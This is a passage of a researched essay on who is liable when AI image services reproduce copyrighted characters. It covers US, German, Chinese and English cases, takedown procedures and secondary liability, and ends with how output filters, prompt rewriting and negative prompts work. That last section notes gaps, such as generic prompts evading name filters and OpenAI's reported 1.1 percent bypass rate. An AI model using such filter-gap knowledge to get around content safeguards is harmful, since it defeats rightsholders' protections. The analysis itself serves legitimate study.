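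The examples in the complaint mostly name the character, as in a prompt for R2-D2 and C-3PO walking near a spaceship. But in a passage quoted by Loeb & Loeb, the studios also allege that the outputs often contain costumes, accessories and background elements "beyond what was specified in the prompt". This is the most useful allegation for the owner of the old games, because a user who asks for C-3PO leaves his gold plating to the model, and one who asks for an antlered guardian has not even identified the character.

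Nanonoble asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026), it argued that any training had happened outside the United States, beyond the reach of US copyright law. It also relied on *Cox* to contest the contributory claim. Its boldest argument was that the 52 videos on which the studios primarily relied could not show infringement, because the studios' own lawyers had generated them and a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright.

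*Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994) offers an older answer to this argument. A photography company sent an investigator to a photo lab with copyrighted portraits to ask for copies. The appeals court held that the lab had infringed, because hiring someone to investigate infringement does not authorise the copying. A lawyer who tests a generator can make a similar point, though in that case the lab's employees had made the copies by hand. The lawyer Aaron Moss, quoted in the same article, noted that the studios also had other evidence, including videos of their characters that subscribers had posted on Instagram.

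Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions to dismiss on 22 May 2026. His order dealt with four main points.

The companies had argued that US courts had no jurisdiction over them. No single state had strong enough ties to them, so the judge considered their contacts with the whole country. Loeb & Loeb report that an application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough at this stage. The parties disputed some facts, and MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge as saying he had to resolve "competing evidence" in the studios' favour. The jurisdiction ruling could help a small owner, because the service that made an unwitting copy may be run from abroad. But it does not cover a foreign company with no meaningful US contacts, and even a favourable judgment can be expensive to enforce overseas.

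The companies also argued that the studios had not shown valid copyrights in the characters, separate from those in the films. Blumenfeld rejected this too, because the famous characters in the complaint passed the *Towle* test.

The judge accepted the lawyers' sample outputs as plausible evidence that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* shows that he reproduced the example with R2-D2 and C-3PO in his opinion. The direct claims therefore survived along with the secondary ones. In Loeb & Loeb's account, he relied on how readily the service returned the characters and did not analyze the photocopier and video recorder cases. The order is better evidence that a court will let a direct claim against an operator go forward than that the operator makes the copy.

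The fourth point was inducement. MiniMax had marketed Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes promotional clips of the studios' characters and sponsored tutorials that showed users how to generate, for example, Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. The judge found these allegations were enough for contributory liability, because the companies had taken active steps to encourage infringement. An operator has no reason to advertise with a character from a series that nobody has sold since 1998, so the old games' owner could not use this part of the ruling.

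A motion to dismiss tests whether the facts alleged in the complaint would amount to infringement if they were true. The judge did not find that MiniMax had trained on the studios' films, that any particular video infringed, or that the prompts left the details to the model. MiniMax can still contest all of this, as well as who made the copies. The decision does not bind the judge in the Midjourney case, although both judges sit in the same federal court. A later plaintiff can cite it to get past the motion to dismiss, which matters for a small copyright owner because discovery begins afterwards.

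### OpenAI and the song lyrics in Munich

A German court has gone further and decided who was responsible. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA's testers had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics, and it had returned them largely intact. OpenAI argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they produce them with their prompts.

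The Munich Regional Court rejected this in November 2025, holding that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in the outputs and made them available to the public. OpenAI ran the models, had chosen the lyrics as training data, and was responsible for the models' design and their memorisation of the texts. Because the prompts were simple, the models largely determined what the answers contained. The court also held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model.

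The reasoning fits the partners' case even better than GEMA's. Someone who asks for the words of a named song has identified the work and knows that somebody wrote it. If the operator is responsible even then, it is hard to see why responsibility should shift to a user who asked for moss and antlers. The emphasis on simple prompts also suggests that a user who pastes in half a song and works to get the rest from the model might be treated differently.

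The judgment is harder to apply when one company develops the model and another runs it. OpenAI both trained and ran the models. The operator in the invented case neither selected the training data nor designed the model, so several of the court's reasons would apply to the developer instead. Copying is also harder to dispute with song lyrics than with a redrawn character, because a long word-for-word match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

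The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to pay damages, and it refused OpenAI's request for six months to adapt. It considered OpenAI at least negligent. An operator whose model reproduced a forgotten guardian character might have a better defence against negligence, because requests for such a character are much harder to foresee than requests for famous songs. That defence would not protect it from an injunction. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the judgment was not final.

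### A borrowed model in Guangzhou

The Guangzhou Internet Court had already decided a case about an operator that did not train its own model, in February 2024. The company with exclusive rights in China to Ultraman, a giant superhero from a long-running Japanese television series, sued a website that charged for AI drawing. The website got its pictures from another company's model through an online connection. When the rightsholder asked for Ultraman, the site returned recognisable pictures of him, and it also combined his features with other styles.

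The court held that the website had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, even though it used a third party's model. The website had to prevent its service from returning Ultraman in response to normal prompts, for example by filtering keywords. The court refused to order the website to delete training data, because the website had not trained the model.

In setting damages, the court also considered whether the operator was at fault. The website had no channel for complaints, did not warn users about infringement and did not mark its pictures as AI-generated. These precautions are the same for every work, so an operator that neglects them could be at fault even if it has never heard of the character. The rightsholder claimed 300,000 yuan, and the court awarded 10,000 (about $1,400), including the rightsholder's costs.

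The order to filter keywords would do little to protect the forest guardian. A filter can catch requests for Ultraman because people type his name. The partners never typed the guardian's name, and an operator can hardly ban a word as common as "antlers".

Other Chinese courts have treated platforms more leniently when users supplied the protected material. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe a consensus among courts in three regions that a platform is not a direct infringer if its users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the result. One reason is that the platform has not supplied the infringing material. By that reasoning, the Guangzhou website and the service that returned the guardian would be direct infringers, because the character was already in the model each offered.

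### What the English court left undecided

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* did not decide who is liable for outputs under copyright law, though it is often cited as an English victory for developers. Getty, which licenses photographs, had claimed that Stable Diffusion infringed copyright both in training and through its outputs. It dropped both claims during the trial in 2025, the first because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and the second because Stability had blocked the prompts behind the disputed outputs.

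The remaining claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it in November 2025 because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. A week later, the Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's models, though on different evidence. In December 2025, the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal her ruling on the model, but the appeal does not revive the claim about outputs.

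The judgment's trademark section does contain a hint. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The judge rejected this for Stability's own services, since users had no control over the training data that caused the watermarks. She found infringement in only a small number of cases, and trademark infringement depends on who used a sign in business, not who copied a work. Still, an unrequested watermark comes from the training data, as does an unrequested lantern, so a copyright court may find the comparison useful.

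Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that the trial judge also questioned how much Getty's own test pictures proved about what ordinary users generate "in the wild". Nanonoble later raised the same evidence problem in California.

### A character that nobody advertised or requested

On this question, the owner of the old games is in a stronger position than the film companies. Its lawyers do not need to generate examples, because the guardian reached a real customer and is already in a finished product. The operator's logs contain the prompt and the picture, and the prompt does not mention a mask, lantern or keys. The partners also have good reason to hand over their own copies of both, which support their claim that they did not know the character.

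The owner should still test the service. If the owner enters the partners' prompt 1,000 times and gets the guardian in three results, the operator will say that its service does not "readily" produce the character and that the partners happened to pick a rare picture. But a single copy is enough for direct infringement. The low rate matters more to the remedy, because a judge may hesitate to order a costly change to a service over a picture that almost nobody receives.

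The German and Chinese rulings support holding the operator responsible for the first copy, and the US cases do not rule it out. The owner of a little-known franchise has particular reason to make this argument, because it cannot point to an advertisement or an earlier warning that would show the operator's intent. But neither ruling matches that owner's exact situation. The Munich defendant had trained its own model, and the Guangzhou website returned a famous character whose name the user had typed. An operator that runs someone else's model and returns an unknown character after a generic prompt has the best chance of persuading a court that it did too little to count as the infringer.

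Winning may not bring in much money either. According to Disney's complaint against MiniMax, the most expensive Hailuo AI plan costs $199.99 a month for 20,000 credits, and generating an image uses one credit. At that rate, the service earns about one cent per image. An owner who can claim only actual losses and the operator's profits would gain almost nothing from the picture itself. If the old publisher registered the games in time, the owner could instead seek statutory damages. The owner could sue the studio and the operator together, but if a court held them jointly liable, the owner would normally receive one award for the work, not one from each.

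Even if a court ruled that the operator made the first copy, the partners would still be liable for adapting, displaying and selling the character. The older cases on photocopiers and video recorders do not help them with those acts, because the partners, not an automatic system, chose to put the guardian in their game.

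## When a provider or host answers for what its users make

If a court decides that the two partners, not the image service, made the picture of the forest guardian, the owner of the old adventure games can still sue the companies that helped them. Secondary liability requires a direct infringement by someone else, and the partners committed one when they copied the figure into their game and sold it. The owner could pursue the operator of the image service, the developer that released the model, the hosting platform that offered it for download, or the store that sold the game. Each one's liability depends on what it intended, what it earned and, in some countries, what it should have noticed.

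### Contributory liability before and after *Cox*

For about fifty years, US appeals courts held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces this test to a 1971 decision. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the appeals court that covers California adapted it to the internet, holding that the operator of a computer system can be liable if it knows that specific infringing material is available on the system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and does not take them. Under that rule, the owner of a forgotten game could have sent an image service one well-documented letter and exposed it to liability if it then failed to take such measures.

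The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Record labels had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of suspected infringement in two years. Cox answered with a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings. In the same period it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury had awarded the labels $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

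All nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a plaintiff can prove the necessary intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it, so knowing that customers infringe is not enough.

Both kinds of proof come from older cases. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people could use them lawfully. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company that had courted former users of Napster, a service known for pirated music. Since 2026, according to Ochoa, these seem to be the only kinds of proof that remain. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to this limit and would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which could cover a provider that is substantially certain a particular customer will infringe and serves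 them anyway.

The operator in the invented case should benefit from the majority's rule. Its customers make portraits, logos and landscapes as well as game characters, so its service is hardly tailored to infringement, and it never advertised with the guardian. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general AI tools. Taken literally, *Cox* would protect the operator from a contributory claim even if its service kept producing the guardian for other customers after the owner's letter.

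The majority in Cox applied the same rule to products and services, and lower courts have to follow it, but there is a reasonable objection to going that far. As Ochoa points out, Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them a recorder, whereas a service provider deals with its customers continuously and may learn which of them infringe. An image service is more closely involved than Cox was, because it computes each picture on its own machines and could refuse to return the next one.

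### Which claims have survived

*The New York Times* argued that people infringed its copyright when they got its articles out of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI contributed to that infringement. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the claim proceed because the newspaper had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew what users were doing. After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim and the newspaper dropped it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*. Concord, a music publisher, had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic.

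The Times then tried to accuse Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's own infringement by building a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models. In August 2026, Stein refused to let the Times and the *Daily News* add new theories of this kind. He also dismissed their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by end users, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the newspapers cannot bring those claims again.

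Stein's order has little weight as a precedent because the newspapers had already agreed to the dismissal, so he did not have to interpret *Cox*. It does show that well-funded plaintiffs with famous material did not expect to win on knowledge alone. The owner of the old games has even less evidence of what an AI company intended.

The writers who sued in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* did better because they challenged something much narrower than a chatbot. NVIDIA offers software for building language models, and it allegedly gave customers scripts (small programs) to download and prepare a dataset called The Pile. The writers said the dataset included about 196,640 books, among them their own. NVIDIA replied that the scripts were part of a general toolkit with many lawful uses.

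In May 2026, the judge considered the scripts separately from the toolkit and let the contributory claim proceed. As alleged, the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. The judge also accepted the inducement theory, although the authors had alleged no advertising. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* explains that the court treated advertising as only one example of an inducing act. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another law firm, stresses that the authors must still prove what the scripts were for and whether the dataset contained their works.

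This reasoning could matter for LoRA files, the small add-ons that teach a model one character. A hosting platform with thousands of models and pictures has many lawful uses, but a LoRA that draws only the forest guardian has few beyond pictures that the owner permits or that qualify as fair use. If a court examined the file separately, as the judge in *Nazemian* examined the scripts, the fan who trained and uploaded it would be an obvious defendant. A vague title such as "mossy woodland spirits" would not change what the file does. The case against the platform is weaker, because NVIDIA allegedly developed its own scripts, while the platform only stores a file that the fan made.

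Developers that release general models for download may face another version of the inducement claim. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists pointed to a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Judge Orrick let their claims proceed in August 2024. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes him as saying that whether the claim was for direct infringement or inducement "depends on how Stable Diffusion works". The executive's statement would cover obscure images too, so the owner of a little-known work could cite it. But the ruling predates *Cox*, and a court might now require clearer evidence that the developer encouraged people to infringe.

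A ruling about ordinary photographs is more encouraging for small owners. Michael Grecco Productions, a photographer's company, had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices, and Twitter allegedly did nothing. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the company's claims. The judge reasoned that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether anyone at Twitter had heard of the photographs, because the notices identified them.

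Higher courts may well reject this distinction. In Ochoa's literal reading of *Cox*, a provider is liable only if it takes affirmative steps to promote infringement, and knowing about specific infringing files is not enough. Ignoring a notice probably does not qualify as an affirmative step. In April 2026, the Supreme Court also vacated an appeals court decision against another internet provider, Grande, and sent the case back for reconsideration. The appeals court had applied the older rule about simple measures.

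### Midjourney's motion of July 2026

Midjourney has asked a court to apply *Cox* to an image generator. On 21 July 2026, it moved for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the parties' written claims and answers before trial. It argued that a service is not contributorily liable merely because some users use it to infringe, and that neither Disney nor Warner Bros. had alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

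Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that the motion also maintains there is no evidence that Midjourney displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. This is somewhat at odds with Midjourney's earlier admission that its searchable Explore gallery may display pictures its users have made. A subscriber who finds Batman in that gallery learns that the service will draw him. It is hard to settle whether displaying such a picture amounts to encouragement before the parties have examined what the gallery contained and who chose its contents.

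The studios answered in August with two main arguments. They pointed out that Midjourney's motion attacks a claim that also includes vicarious infringement, so the claim could survive even without the contributory theory. Williams explains in *AI Litigation Tracker* that they also argued they can prove inducement. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) quotes their statement that the complaints are "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent to facilitate infringement.

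Midjourney replied on 25 August that the studios rely on unreasonable inferences and on third parties' conduct, for which it is not responsible. According to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026), the company insists that encouragement must be "clear" and "affirmative". The motion was still pending before Judge John Kronstadt in mid-October, according to PayAuthors, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

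If the court rejects the motion, a ruling that allows the vicarious claim to proceed would be more useful to a little-known owner than a ruling on inducement, because the vicarious claim does not require intent. A ruling on inducement would probably depend on the studios' famous characters, as in the MiniMax case, where the judge relied on advertisements that featured them.

Plaintiffs also have to be careful how they label such claims. In a dispute between Eminem's publisher and Meta, the court relied on *Cox* to dismiss a separate inducement claim because inducement is only a way of proving contributory liability (Loeb & Loeb, *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v. Meta Platforms Inc et al*, 2026).

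### Vicarious liability

*Cox* did not change the rules on vicarious liability, which requires control over the infringer and a direct profit from the infringement, but not knowledge of it. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963), a federal appeals court held a chain of stores liable for bootleg records that an independent business sold on its premises. The chain did not know about the bootlegs, but it took 10 or 12 percent of the receipts and could tell the business how to behave. An operator likewise could not defend itself just by showing that it had never heard of the forest guardian.

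Control is easier to prove against an operator than against a developer that has released its weights. According to Ochoa, most courts have accepted the ability to cut off a user's access as sufficient control. The studios suing Midjourney go further. They argue that the company can exclude works from its training data and control what its subscribers type, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of their complaint. The operator in the invented case did not choose the training data, but every prompt and picture passes through its machines, and it can close the partners' account.

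A developer that offers its model for download cannot do any of this once someone has copied the file. In *Nazemian*, the judge dismissed the vicarious claim because the authors had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books. The judge let the authors try again.

Obscurity may still help an operator on this point. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the appeals court found that Google could not practically police infringement on other people's websites, partly because its software could not compare every picture online with every copyrighted picture. An image service that can block Darth Vader may have no practical way to block a character that neither its staff nor its software would recognise. The owner can reply that the service has full power over its own outputs and has not built the tools to use it. That reply becomes stronger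 once the owner has sent the service pictures of the guardian.

The direct-profit requirement is the greater obstacle. At an earlier stage of the *Cox* case, an appeals court threw out the vicarious verdict because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee and Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. The labels had not shown that the chance to infringe attracted customers. The Supreme Court declined their request to review this part of the decision.

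*Perfect 10 v. Giganews* set an even stricter rule in California. The appeals court required a link between the defendant's profit and infringement of the plaintiff's own works, so customers coming for pirated material in general was not enough. Disney can argue that people pay for Midjourney because it draws Darth Vader, but the owner of the old games can't make the same argument about characters that customers have never heard of.

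If the service charges by the picture, the owner has a somewhat better argument, because the operator earned a little money, perhaps one cent, from generating the guardian. That payment is more like the chain store's share of each bootleg record than Cox's monthly fee. A court might accept that argument, or it might still ask whether the guardian attracted the customer. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), Midjourney denies profiting from the alleged infringement at all.

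The game store may be the best target for a vicarious claim in the invented case. It can remove the game at any time, and it takes a share of each sale. At Steam's standard 30 percent commission, it would have kept $18,000 of the game's $60,000 in revenue. The store could argue that players bought the game for other reasons, but its income comes directly from selling copies that contain the guardian. It may also be a direct infringer, since it displays the figure and helps distribute the game.

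Vicarious liability may therefore become the main secondary claim against companies that run image services when the characters are famous. If the characters are little known, however, its profit requirement excludes many of the cases that contributory liability's intent requirement also excludes.

### Can the safe harbour cover generated images?

Since 1998, section 512(c) of the US Copyright Act has protected websites from damages for infringing material that they store at the direction of their users. The protection applies to direct, contributory and vicarious claims. To qualify, a website must

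- register an agent who receives complaints, and have a policy of terminating repeat infringers;
- remove material promptly once it receives a proper notice or otherwise learns of the infringement; and
- not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

The website does not have to search for infringements. Courts have also held that it must remove material only if it knows of the specific infringing material, so knowing generally that users upload pirated pictures is not enough. This favours websites that host material depicting obscure characters. If staff look at a LoRA of the forest guardian and see an ordinary fantasy creature, the website keeps its protection.

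Justice Sotomayor complained that *Cox* makes these rules obsolete, because internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability. Her point applies less to websites that store files, because *Cox* does not protect them from direct or vicarious claims. Ochoa therefore expects these sites to keep their takedown procedures.

Courts have not settled whether a generated picture counts as material stored at a user's direction. The answer probably depends on what the copyright owner complains about.

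| What the owner complains about | Who supplied the protected design | Is the safe harbour likely to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A LoRA file of the guardian on a hosting platform | The fan who uploaded the file | Yes |
| A picture made elsewhere and posted on an image-sharing site | The user who posted it | Yes |
| A picture made by the service and published by a user in its gallery | The service's model | Unclear |
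| The act of generating the picture | The service's model | Probably not |

An operator can argue that the user directed everything in the last two rows, from the prompt to the decision to keep the picture. Courts have read "storage" generously before, letting video sites keep their protection even though their software automatically converted uploaded videos and played them to other people. But those videos came from users, while the mask, lantern and keys came from the model. The safe harbour also covers only infringement that results from storage, and the operator would have made an infringing copy even if it had deleted the picture a second later.

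Displaying generated pictures in a gallery is closer to what video sites do, if users decide what to publish. The operator's position is weaker if its employees choose the pictures. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), the federal appeals court for California would not assume that LiveJournal stored posts on a celebrity gossip forum at users' direction when moderators had reviewed and approved them.

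Midjourney has nevertheless argued that the studios should have used the takedown procedure. According to Graphic Policy, it wanted them to identify specific pictures and their web addresses, which would have let the users respond. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* explains that the studios had sent letters describing the infringement and allege that Midjourney ignored the letters. A copyright owner can reasonably identify addresses in a public gallery, but it cannot do so for pictures that subscribers keep in private accounts or that the service has yet to generate.

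### Chinese rulings on shared LoRA files

Chinese courts have ruled on questions about LoRA files that US courts have not yet reached. They hold a platform liable for helping its users to infringe if it knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Platforms have no general duty to inspect everything in advance. But under the Supreme People's Court's 2012 rules, judges decide what a platform should have known partly by considering how well known the work is and how obvious the infringement is, so a work's obscurity explicitly counts in the platform's favour.

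The leading case also concerns Ultraman, the television superhero in the Guangzhou ruling. This time the defendant, a Hangzhou company, ran a platform where people could generate pictures and train and share LoRA files. Some users trained LoRA files on pictures of Ultraman and published the files on the platform. Other users could then combine these files with a general model to produce Ultraman in new poses. The company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman sued the platform.

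In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, because it should have noticed the infringement and did not take the necessary measures. The court found no direct infringement by the platform, because its users had supplied the pictures and trained and published the files. A higher court in Hangzhou upheld the judgment in December 2024. The platform had to stop and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,100). The table lists the factors the court weighed and how they might apply to a LoRA of the forest guardian.

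| Factor | The Ultraman files | A LoRA of the forest guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service and its income | The platform let users train and share files, and earned money from paying users | The same |
| Fame of the work | Very well known in China | Known to a few fans |
| Obviousness of the infringement | Ultraman appeared in prominent parts of the site, where the platform could easily notice him | A picture of an unfamiliar creature, possibly under a vague title |
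| Likely consequences | The files reproduced the character reliably, and anyone could reuse them | The same, though probably with fewer downloads |
| Precautions | The platform could have blocked the material, and did so after the owner sued | The platform would not know what to block |

The first and fourth factors would count against the platform whatever the character. A site that invites people to train files on a handful of pictures can expect some of them to choose protected characters, and it can warn them and provide a complaints channel. The other three factors mostly favour the platform when the work is obscure. A court that gave them the same weight as in the Ultraman case would probably find that the platform could not be expected to notice the guardian.

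In November 2025, a Shanghai court ruled on a LoRA of Medusa, a character from the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. It held the user who had trained the LoRA liable, but not the platform that hosted it. A higher court had upheld the judgment by May 2026. The series has a very large audience in China, so the case suggests that a character's popularity does not automatically make the host liable. The case does not show how a court would treat a little-known character, although the host should have an easier defence.

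The liability of the person who trained the file is of limited practical help to the owner of an obscure franchise. A fan who makes a LoRA from screenshots of the old games plainly knows the guardian and cannot claim to have copied it by accident. But that fan may be anonymous, live in another country or have no money. In the United States, an owner can use a section 512(h) subpoena to make a host identify an alleged infringer, but would still have to decide whether suing one of the franchise's few remaining fans was worthwhile.

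### What a notice can achieve

Companies can defend themselves much more easily against the owner of the old series than against the owners of Ultraman or Batman, because they did not use the guardian in advertising, it did not attract their customers, and their moderators would not have recognised it. A notice removes the last defence by giving the company pictures of the guardian and the name of somebody who claims to own it.

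In the United States, a valid takedown notice must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing material, with enough information for the website to find that material. The sender must sign the notice, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. They must also confirm that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner. They must consider fair use before sending the notice, and they may be liable for knowingly making a false claim. The owner needs neither a lawyer nor a copyright registration, so this is one of the few remedies a hobbyist game maker can afford.

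How much the notice accomplishes depends on who receives it.

| Recipient | What the owner can point to | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Platform that hosts a LoRA of the guardian | The page where users download the file | The file disappears, but copies under other titles may remain |
| Platform that hosts the developer's general model | The model's page, and pictures that the model can produce | The platform may refuse to remove a whole model because of one character |
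| Operator of the image service | The partners' picture, if the owner can learn where it is stored | The operator deletes one picture, and the model can still draw the guardian |
| Game store | The game's page and the scenes with the guardian | Sales stop, at least for a while |

A takedown works well for the LoRA file and the game, which each have a fixed address, but poorly for an image generator, where the owner is mainly concerned about future images. The owner could send a letter that describes the mask, lantern and keys, with screenshots and the partners' prompt, but would then be asking the operator to prevent future copies, which the takedown procedure was not designed to do.

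An operator that ignores the letter takes some risk, so a cautious one would at least investigate. *Cox* probably protects it from a contributory claim, although the photographer's case against Twitter suggests that some judges will disagree. *Cox* does not help if a court decides that the operator itself makes the pictures. Copies of the guardian generated after the letter could then count as wilful infringement, which can greatly increase statutory damages.

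The game's removal from the store may also be temporary. The two partners can send a counter-notice stating that the store removed their game by mistake, and they might well do so, since they honestly believed that the design was new. To keep the safe harbour's protection against a claim by the partners, the store must then restore the game within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues the partners.

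The missing registration then becomes a problem, because the owner of a US work generally cannot sue until the Copyright Office has decided on the application to register it, which normally takes longer than two weeks. The owner can pay an extra fee for a faster decision, or file a claim with the Copyright Claims Board, which requires only a pending application. An owner who doesn't know about these options may see the game back on sale before the Office decides.

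Under China's Civil Code, a notice must include preliminary evidence of infringement and the sender's real identity. The platform must forward it to the user and take measures that suit the evidence and type of service. The owner of the old games would need to show how it acquired the rights from a publisher that closed years ago, because a moderator could not confirm ownership from general knowledge as easily as with Ultraman.

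If the platform fails to act in time, it shares liability with the user only for the additional harm. Suppose 5,000 people downloaded a LoRA of the guardian before the notice and 200 more downloaded it while the platform ignored the notice. Unless the owner could show that the platform should have noticed the file earlier, the platform would share liability only for the harm from the last 200 downloads.

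## What filters catch and whose works they cover

Even after a takedown, the image service can keep drawing the forest guardian unless the operator has a filter that stops it. Most large services run several filters that stop many requests for famous characters. The guardian would probably have passed all of them, because nearly every filter looks only for characters that someone has told the operator about or trained its software to recognize.

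### From the prompt to the finished picture

Suppose that the operator in the invented case had every common safeguard in place when the partners typed their request.

The first safeguard checks the prompt for names. The operator keeps a list of characters and franchises, or has a language model judge whether the prompt asks for one, and refuses the request if it does. This takes little effort and stops plain requests for Darth Vader, but the partners' prompt contains no name.

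The next method is prompt rewriting, in which a language model makes the prompt more generic before the image model receives it. A request for Darth Vader might become a request for a tall villain in dark armour. The partners' prompt is already generic, so there is nothing to remove.

The operator can also steer the image model away from particular features with a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, and the software combines the two predictions:

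ε̂ = ε₋ + w · (ε₊ − ε₋)

Here ε₊ is the noise predicted for the user's prompt, ε₋ is that predicted for the negative prompt, and w is a number greater than 1. Hoag and colleagues set w to 7.5 for the open models in their test. Because w amplifies the difference between the predictions, each step moves the picture towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. If the operator had listed "bark mask, lantern, brass keys", the partners would probably have received a different guardian. But the operator had no reason to list those terms, and permanently excluding lanterns would frustrate users who want them in their pictures.

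Another check examines the finished picture. A vision model can judge whether it shows a protected character, or the software can convert the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare it with the embeddings of reference pictures. The service withholds the picture if its embedding is close enough to one of the others. This is the only automatic safeguard that checks what the model drew, so it can catch a character that nobody requested. It still requires a reference picture of the character or a vision model that recognises it.

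Complaints are the last safeguard, and the only one that an owner unknown to the operator can start. OpenAI told users of Sora, its video service, that it honours takedown requests from creators who believe an output infringes their work, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. A complaint protects the owner against future pictures only if the operator also adds the character to its other filters, and the studio may already have shipped its game by then.

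Large services combine several of these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a language model that refuses some requests before they reach the image model. A second model then checks the inputs and the finished picture against OpenAI's policies. In OpenAI's tests, about 1.1 percent of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures got one past the checks of the larger of the system's two models. The tests covered sexual content, hate, violence and several other categories, but not copyright. The results in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) don't cover copyright either, so a rightsholder can't learn from either document how often a protected character gets through.

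### Rewriting and negative prompts in 2024

The best published figures on individual safeguards are two years old. After measuring how easily models produce famous characters, He and colleagues tested ways to stop them from doing so. They prompted Playground v2.5 with the names of their 50 characters, had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts using the instructions from OpenAI's DALL·E system, and added several kinds of negative prompts. The keywords in the negative prompts were words closely associated with each character. The table shows averages over three runs.

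| Safeguard | Characters detected, out of 50 | Consistency with the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt "copyrighted character" | 30 | 0.74 |
| Negative prompt with the character's name and ten keywords | 21 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting alone | 14 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, and a negative prompt with "copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 7 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, and a negative prompt with the name and ten keywords | 4 | 0.81 |

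Rewriting alone removed about half of the characters, and the best combination removed about six in seven. That combination also worked on three other image models, where it left two to five characters. It was weaker on a video model, where it reduced the number of characters from 28 to 11.

Rewriting prompts often failed because the new prompt still described the character. The rewritten prompt for Mario, for example, still mentioned his bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls. On average, rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the words that often appear with its name in LAION's captions.

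Rewriting prompts did not lower the consistency score and even raised it slightly, probably because the longer prompts were more detailed. The score is a vision model's estimate of how likely the picture is to show the character's general traits, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Someone who needs Mickey himself, for a parody or under a licence, will not get him, but the picture can still score well. Some measure of this kind is still necessary because, as *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out, a service could avoid all infringement by returning useless random noise.

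For little-known works, the second row matters most. Telling the model to avoid any "copyrighted character" had no effect. This is unsurprising because web captions rarely include a character's copyright status, so the phrase isn't linked to any particular look. The negative prompts helped only when they included a character's name or typical features. He et al. assumed that the operator could work out which character a prompt was likely to produce, and demonstrated two ways of doing so for popular characters.

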